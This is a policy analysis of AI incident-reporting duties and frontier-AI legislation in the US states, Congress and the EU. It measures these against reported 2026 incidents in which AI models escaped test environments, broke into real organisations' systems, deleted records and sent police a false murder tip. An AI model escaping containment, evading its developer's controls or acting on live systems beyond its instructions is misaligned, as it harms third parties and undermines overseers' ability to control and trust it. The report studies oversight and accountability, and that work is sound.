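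A duty on victims to report would have achieved little in the Anthropic cases, because the two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. Some existing rules put the duty on victims, so they would help little when only the developer knows of an incident. A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents they suffer, once detailed rules are in force. Since 2022, India has required companies to report many kinds of cyber incident, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours.

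Early reports can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had behaved recklessly. It admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. In September it also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in its July account of that incident. A short deadline is still useful because victims need to know quickly, but it works best if the company must also send a fuller report later.

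Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, so one company's disclosure helped uncover incidents at another. A confidential report from OpenAI might not have reached Anthropic, which is a good argument for publishing at least part of what regulators receive.

### The demand of 9 October

The Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials that Trump had announced five days earlier, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm, work with the owners of affected systems and cooperate with law enforcement. It also expected Anthropic to be fully open with the public, and warned that it would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

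The Force did not define an incident, specify which office should receive reports or set a time limit for "immediately". Curi and colleagues point out that it also left enforcement and penalties unclear.

The only legal support the statement offers is a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, presumably the White House accord of 29 September. The accord is weak support because it imposes no regulatory requirements and its reports go to a company's own board. The Force's demand also covers every AI company, but the accord could not bind a developer that never agreed to it.

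Existing federal law offers no easy basis for requiring reports of AI incidents. The main computer crime statute punishes people who knowingly break into systems, but it does not require them to report the break-in. The Defense Production Act might be used to require reporting, as it was under President Biden, but the Force did not invoke it.

The Force has no enforcement powers, so it would have to rely on agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. The Commerce Department has more direct leverage over Anthropic, because it could reimpose its export order if the company broke its June promise to report malicious activity. It isn't clear that "malicious activity" includes mistakes by the company's own models, and no other developer made the same deal.

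No published rule or penalty appears to have followed the demand by early December. A month later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, still described the federal government as grappling with the questions that California had already tried to answer. Anthropic has restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), but it announced this in the same report that provoked the demand.

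The demand therefore changed the government's stated position but created no binding duty. Companies may still comply. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 when officials asked, and a developer that hid an incident from this administration would be taking a considerable risk.

### Duties with legal force

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act impose the strongest reporting duties. China has two relevant sets of rules, one on content and one on cybersecurity in general. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to manage safety incidents but not to report each one.

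| Law | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million per violation |
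| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's definition | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
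| China, generative AI measures | Illegal content that a provider discovers on a public service | Promptly | The relevant authority | Officials must protect trade secrets and personal data | Depends on which other law the provider broke |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Serious damage to networks or data, such as a leak affecting over a million people | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Usually the provincial cyberspace office | Officials must protect trade secrets and personal data | 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |
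| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No list of reportable incidents; developers must monitor and respond to safety incidents | None for a single incident | Science ministry, which receives the results of this work | No special rule for incidents | 30 million won, for ignoring an order to correct a violation |

California's threshold for a "catastrophic risk" is very high. The risk must be one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The reporting duty covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for breaking it.

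The European duty is broader and more flexible. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The Act still requires Meta to report serious incidents, but doesn't set a deadline in days. Under the Code, companies also provide updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved an incident, and a final report afterwards. These updates suit cases like Anthropic's, where the first account needed correcting.

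Illinois has also adopted a framework like California's, which Ziosi counts among those that SB 53 inspired.

### Did the incidents produce any of these duties?

Lawmakers had written all of the duties in the table by the time Hugging Face published its notice in July, so none of them can be a response to the incidents of 2026.

China's generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, and its cybersecurity incident measures in November 2025. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the duty to report serious incidents began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, three days after Anthropic's first disclosure, but legislators had set that date two years earlier. South Korea passed its law in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026.

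California's reporting requirement under SB 53 began on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to SB 53. The RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so New York received no mandatory reports about any of the incidents.

Only the October demand can be a response to the incidents, and the Force explicitly said it was one. That is unusually clear evidence of what caused an AI policy. But the incidents involved government websites as well as powerful models, and officials may have worried more about false visa applications than about the models' abilities. The model that sent the false murder tip was a small one that Anthropic had released a year earlier.

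The older laws show that legislators did not have to wait for an accident before requiring reports. The incidents were therefore an early test of whether the laws' definitions would cover what actually goes wrong. California's lawmakers wanted incident reports partly as evidence for later policy. This fits what Ziosi calls a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage their own risks and disclose what they find, and public bodies check.

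### The false tip under each law

At 11:27pm on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 told the Philadelphia police that it had seen someone matching a description near the scene of an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not ban submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached a homicide investigator.

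Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

California's law would not have required a report. Nobody died or was injured, and the tip, which went to a spam folder, did not come close to causing a catastrophe. The model deceived the police, but SB 53 covers deception only when it is aimed at the developer. It is also unclear whether the law applies to Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic has not published how much computing power it used to train the model. If the tip had counted as an incident, nine days would have been within California's 15-day limit.

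New York's law, had it been in force, probably would not have required a report either. The legislature originally passed a wider definition of a reportable incident, which included a model acting without a user's request if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That comes closer to covering the Philadelphia case, but one implausible tip is poor evidence that a model might cause mass deaths. For a reportable incident, a nine-day wait would have exceeded New York's 72-hour limit.

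The tip also falls outside the European definition of a serious incident. It did no serious harm to anyone's health, property or rights, and filling in a public form is not a serious cybersecurity breach. If detectives had acted on the tip and arrested an innocent person, the case for calling it a serious incident would be much stronger. Even then, the European Union would have to decide how far its rights law applies to an arrest in Philadelphia.

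China's generative AI measures did not apply to the false police tip, though it might count as illegal content under them. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and this was an internal exercise by a company that offers no such services there. The tip also didn't cause the kind of damage to networks or data that would trigger China's cybersecurity rules. South Korea would not have required a separate report, no matter how serious the harm.

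So no law in the table would have required Anthropic to report the tip. Only the October demand, which has the least legal force of these instruments, is broad enough to cover it, because it applies to "incidents" without defining them. The demand was for immediate reporting, and a nine-day wait is hard to call immediate.

### Would the break-ins have counted?

The hacking cases were much more serious, but California's law might not have required companies to report them either. Publicly known damage is far below the $1 billion threshold, and none of the companies has reported a death or injury. The remaining clause covers models that deceive their developer, and Anthropic reported that Claude never tried to hide its actions. The clause is more likely to apply to OpenAI's escape, since its models did get past the company's controls, but a lawyer could argue that exploiting a software flaw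 is not deception.

The EU Code fits better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July, so if any of them qualified, the five-day reporting deadline would have been 29 July, a day before the company disclosed the incidents publicly. Anthropic may have told the AI Office privately, as such reports are not normally published.

Anthropic would have a possible defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and all four of its cases happened in evaluations of a kind it runs before releasing models. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Anthropic did test its models on real companies, though it never intended to. It would be strange if a developer could avoid reporting a break-in because it wrongly believed its test was isolated from real systems.

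### How much should companies have to report?

Lowering the threshold would catch more incidents, but perhaps far too many. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. If companies took the Force literally and sent every incident to Washington immediately, officials would struggle to find the few that mattered. Ziosi wants California to receive enough information about serious incidents, and considers sorting through reports one of the main problems in carrying out the law.

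Governments could separate the duty to tell a regulator from the duty to tell the victim. A regulator can wait for a monthly summary of minor cases, but Philadelphia's police needed to know quickly that a tip was false. Data protection laws already do roughly this, sometimes requiring companies to notify both the authorities and the people whose personal data has leaked. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU rules on general-purpose models focus on reporting to the authorities. The October demand is better in this respect because it also called for Anthropic to be open with the organisations involved.

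Faster reporting would have shortened the Philadelphia delay by nine days at most. The other 72 days passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a deadline that starts at discovery would not have prevented that part of the delay. Such a deadline may also discourage developers from searching their records, because they have to report only what they find. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only by reviewing tests that its first search had missed.

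Automatic monitoring could help more with this part of the delay. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new system that alerts a human when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. But Anthropic had sent Haiku 4.5 to work on live webpages, so a monitor looking for unexpected access might not have caught the tip.

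## What have California, New York and Congress done by legislation?

California and New York have made some of AI companies' voluntary safety promises compulsory. Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier models, though its members have proposed measures ranging from published safety plans to an outright ban. The federal government has instead put much of its effort into trying to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress hasn't passed a law to do that either.

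### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, a yearly independent audit. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and would have let the state sue them over harm their models caused. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Pho (2026) notes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of opposing the bill.

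Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold was probably not his main objection. The bills differ more in what they require of developers. SB 53 dropped the shutdown and audit requirements, the liability for harm and the power to stop a risky release.

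California kept the duties to disclose. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the law sets no particular standard for these disclosures. A company has to explain "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risks, so it could comply by describing very little. Because the state can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, they may even have a reason to promise less.

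SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the main protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on California's general employment law. An earlier article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), attributed the weaker bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

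### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, so it kept a provision similar to the central one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments, which became law in March 2026, replaced the release ban with duties modelled on SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

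*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences between the two states' laws "minor but meaningful". New York gives developers less time to report incidents. It is also creating an office to receive those reports, oversee developers and publish annual reports, work that California divided among existing bodies. However, the RAISE Act lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections. The new office may be the most important difference, because its staff will be responsible for reading what the companies publish, but it can't show results until the Act takes effect in January.

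Illinois passed a third law, SB 315, in 2026, and legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed others. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus on published safety frameworks is emerging in these bills.

### What SB 53 showed in its first year

SB 53's duties have applied for less than a year, so there is little record of how the law works in practice. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report, whose lead writer was Scott Singer, treats the law as an experiment for producing evidence about AI risks. It finds that California still faces basic choices, including which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks must be. It calls on the state to get better at evaluating models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Three contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports,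 which is a reason to take the report's criticisms of the law more seriously than its praise.

SB 53 had its best test of the year in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho. A law meant to produce evidence about dangerous AI therefore did not require a report on one of the most important AI accidents so far. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. He has a point, because that bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

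California does not appear to have taken any public enforcement action under SB 53 by early December. Every company may have complied, but the state has no routine way to find out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that, without systematic checks, the attorney general would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. It also quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

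The main defence of SB 53 is that stricter rules would soon have become outdated. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by AEI, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing specific safety techniques into law, but a weaker one against audits, since an auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises, whatever they are.

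Californian legislators now want to go much further. On 7 December 2026, the first day of their new session, they introduced several AI bills. In the commentary *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports two of them, AB 1 and SB 27, and describes AB 1 as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been. SB 27 would limit how much computing power companies can devote to AI research and development, require minimum spending on safety and delay the use of new models for AI research. It could also let the state limit how fast capabilities advance. A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

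Capability gains are more likely to have led to SB 27 than to SB 53. SB 53 requires disclosure, which legislators might want at almost any level of capability. SB 27 would restrict the use of AI in AI research, which makes little sense unless models are good at that research. The summer's accidents probably contributed to SB 27 too. Mowshowitz thinks the bill would have been far from politically acceptable a year earlier. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign any of these bills.

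### Washington's attempt to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. The technology industry wants Congress to preempt state AI laws so that companies face one set of rules instead of fifty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that nearly all of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. Only a few of the bills concern frontier developers, so the count is a poor measure of the burden on them.

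Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to curb these laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. A Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), set up the group on 9 January. New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

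In April, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, the only state law that the order criticised by name, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law covered discrimination in decisions such as mortgages and hiring, and did not regulate frontier models as such. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the commission nor the president can cancel state laws. EPIC is right about the president, because an executive order isn't a statute. The commission's theory is harder to dismiss because federal regulations can sometimes override state law, though the proposed policy statement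 would not be a regulation.

The pressure may still have had some effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled. However, the state had already postponed the original law before Trump's order, so the lawsuit was not the only reason. The effect is clearer in Utah, where a frontier AI bill proposed by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia died in the state senate after the administration called it "unfixable" in a letter (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator.

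By December 2026, the campaign had produced no federal statute, and SB 53 remained in force. In March, the White House had asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which only Congress can provide.

### The main federal bills

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Three of them address gains in AI capabilities especially directly.

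| Bill | What triggers it | Main duty | Agency | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Submit the model for government testing before release | Department of Energy | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; further duties depend on revenue and spending | Publish safety information; larger developers must also accept outside checks | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | In House committees; a revision is under way |
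| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, or traits listed as its "precursors" | Do not build it | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Not law |

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory evaluation of frontier AI models in 2025, months before Mythos. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts the plan with the voluntary commitments of the time. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains that the Energy Department would have 90 days to start testing and that nobody could deploy a covered model without complying. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Of the three bills, this one is closest to what many people wrongly thought Executive Order 14409 had done.

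Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, which would also pause the development of advanced AI. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would cover existing AI systems. Listing precursor traits of superintelligence creates that risk, but without such a list the ban might apply too late to be useful.

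The FRONTIER Act has the best prospects because it has sponsors from both parties, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In June, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, they published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). They introduced the revised bill in July. One sponsor cited that week's escape from a developer's test environment, according to Capitol Releases, but they had published the draft before the escape.

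The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a bill with three tiers of duties. Every developer above the compute threshold would publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside organisation would conduct continuous assessments, with access to unredacted records. The spending test would cover a heavily funded laboratory with few customers, which SB 53 does not require to publish a framework. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

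The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic complained that Commerce had withdrawn its models without a fair or transparent process. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and a provisional order would expire after 45 days. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The government could not use any other federal power to restrict a model because of such a risk. Officials might still avoid this limit by citing a different risk, since they justified the June order by the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models.

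In exchange, the July bill would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws that impose such duties. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this restriction on states and to the bill's omitting the route for whistleblowers that had been in the June draft.

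The OpenAI accident did little to speed up the bill. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models and asked for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus in Congress and that the president still opposed regulation.

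### Prospects in the new Congress

All three bills lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to differing state laws.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version of her bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws would survive if they protected people more than the federal law did. California could then keep the stricter parts of SB 53 and pass AB 1. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) warns of a conflict between the new Californian bills and the Great American AI Act, but that draft is no longer the best guide to what Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, wants.

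The floor makes the bill easier for Democrats to support and harder for Trump to sign. The industry has much less reason to accept audits and fines that add to state rules than ones that replace them. Trump could veto the bill, and an override would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. The remaining Republican sponsors may also object, since the July text gave states far less freedom.

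A federal law on transparency and outside audits is therefore possible in 2027, and would be more likely if Democrats gave up part of the floor or another serious accident changed Trump's mind. Compulsory testing before release has support in both parties but would face the same veto. A general ban on superintelligence has little chance. Casar seems to recognise this, since in November he named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the new Congress. The Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature, and might use them to obtain the testing framework that the White House has refused to publish.

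## How has the European Union changed rules it had already written into law?

The European Union already had a law covering frontier models, the AI Act, before Mythos. In late July 2026 it postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI. Less than a week later, on 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for the most capable models. Both changes were under way before Mythos. But the Commission soon had reason to use its new powers, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments.

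### What the Act requires of systemic-risk models

Article 55 of the AI Act has applied to developers of systemic-risk models since August 2025. *Article 55*, an online copy of the text from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists four duties. Developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including attacking a model to find its weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders, and report serious incidents.

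The article doesn't specify which tests to run or how much security is enough, but the voluntary Code of Practice fills in much of this detail. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a safety framework and to send the AI Office a report on each new systemic-risk model. They must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. The Code also provides for external evaluations, and the European Commission has consulted experts on how qualified and independent the evaluators need to be.

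The European Union, unlike the United States, requires evaluation, but developers do most of it themselves or choose who does it. Officials do not have to test or approve a model before it launches.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Meta has the same duties under Article 55 and faces the same fines as the signatories, but it has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which in practice means designing its own method and persuading officials that it is good enough.

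A company that signs the Code can follow it and still break the law. According to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company is complying. The main benefit of signing is knowing in advance what officials will look for.

### The digital omnibus

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, assessing credit or helping the police. These rules depend on what people use a system for, so a simple program can be high-risk, while Article 55 depends on how capable a model is. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

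The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the digital omnibus. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The final text appeared on 24 July and took effect three days later. *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Garrigues, describes the text as appearing "at the very last minute".

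| Rule | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
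| Duties for systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The omnibus also relaxed some smaller duties. For example, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must still take steps to help them learn.

In other ways the omnibus strengthened enforcement, as another law firm's briefing, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), explains. The AI Office now supervises most products, such as chatbots, that developers build on their own general-purpose models. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. When investigating these products, its officials can enter a company's European offices and copy the company's records. The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company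 that refuses to cooperate.

The Commission proposed the delay almost five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so Mythos did not cause it. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Negotiators had known about Mythos for a month when they reached their deal, and they neither postponed nor tightened the duties in Article 55. In Hall's terms, the postponement was a first-order change. The ban on sexual images comes closest to a response to what AI can do, since the recitals cite the "widespread use" of systems that make them, but officials' alarm about Mythos was not about image generation.

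### What the Commission can do since 2 August

For a year, developers had duties under Article 55 that the Commission could not enforce. The Commission can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Under Article 93, it can also request that a developer reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses such a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

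The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. Beyond ordinary access to a model, the Commission can require its weights, source code and hosting systems, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. Outside experts have to disclose recent contracts with AI companies, because the Commission must consider at least the previous 12 months when it judges their independence.

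Before fining a company, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, and its outside lawyers and experts can see the evidence. The company can instead offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that commitment binding. Anthropic's June commitments to the US Commerce Department had no such basis in statute.

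The Commission can act faster in an emergency. It can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. This power is the closest European equivalent to Commerce's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it requires evidence of an infringement, and Commerce never accused Anthropic of breaking a law. A developer might challenge the power in court, because it appears in the Commission's own procedural rules and the Act authorises those rules only for evaluations and proceedings.

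The AI Office may not have enough people to use all these powers. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more people, but those hires depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Meanwhile, the omnibus has given the office many more products to supervise. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, which seems sensible given the size of its staff.

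### Did European authorities get access to Mythos?

Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Whether ENISA then tested the model does not seem to be public. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said at the time that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" once the AI Office had its full powers in August.

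Until then, the Commission depended on Anthropic's voluntary cooperation. Article 55 had been in force for eight months when the company announced Mythos Preview, but enforcement had not begun. Britain's AISI had no legal power over Anthropic, but its good working relationship with the company had already allowed it to test the model.

The AI Act could still have applied to Mythos Preview even though Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer places a model on the market when it supplies the model for use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Giving Mythos Preview to a few dozen partners could count as placing it on the market if any of them used it in the EU.

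The Commission also responded with an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which changed its priorities but gave developers no new legal duties. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen warned that advanced AI can produce exploits in minutes or hours at a fraction of the cost of human experts. She said a major vulnerability can sell for over €1 million on the grey market, whereas AI needs only computing power. She called the Commission's response "immediate" and described talks with member states, AI companies and international partners.

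### From questions to investigations

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face weeks before the Commission's new powers took effect. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe's response had been "silence". Researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission urging it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve".

The Commission began by collecting information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission called a special meeting of the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, for 9 October to discuss loss of control and AI that improves itself. Virkkunen told the panel that day that the first requests had gone to developers of the most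 advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape from.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open them, perhaps that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, officials wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

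The incidents clearly influenced what the Commission asked about, but the Act had already set the date when its power to ask would begin. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) describes the draft procedural rules, which date from March, before both Mythos and the break-ins.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act did not apply to the break-ins. Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes in its analysis of the Act, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer releases it or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, an unreleased model is not yet legally a general-purpose model, so Article 55 imposes no duties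 on its developer for that model. Several lawyers raised the exemption in October as an obstacle to any case.

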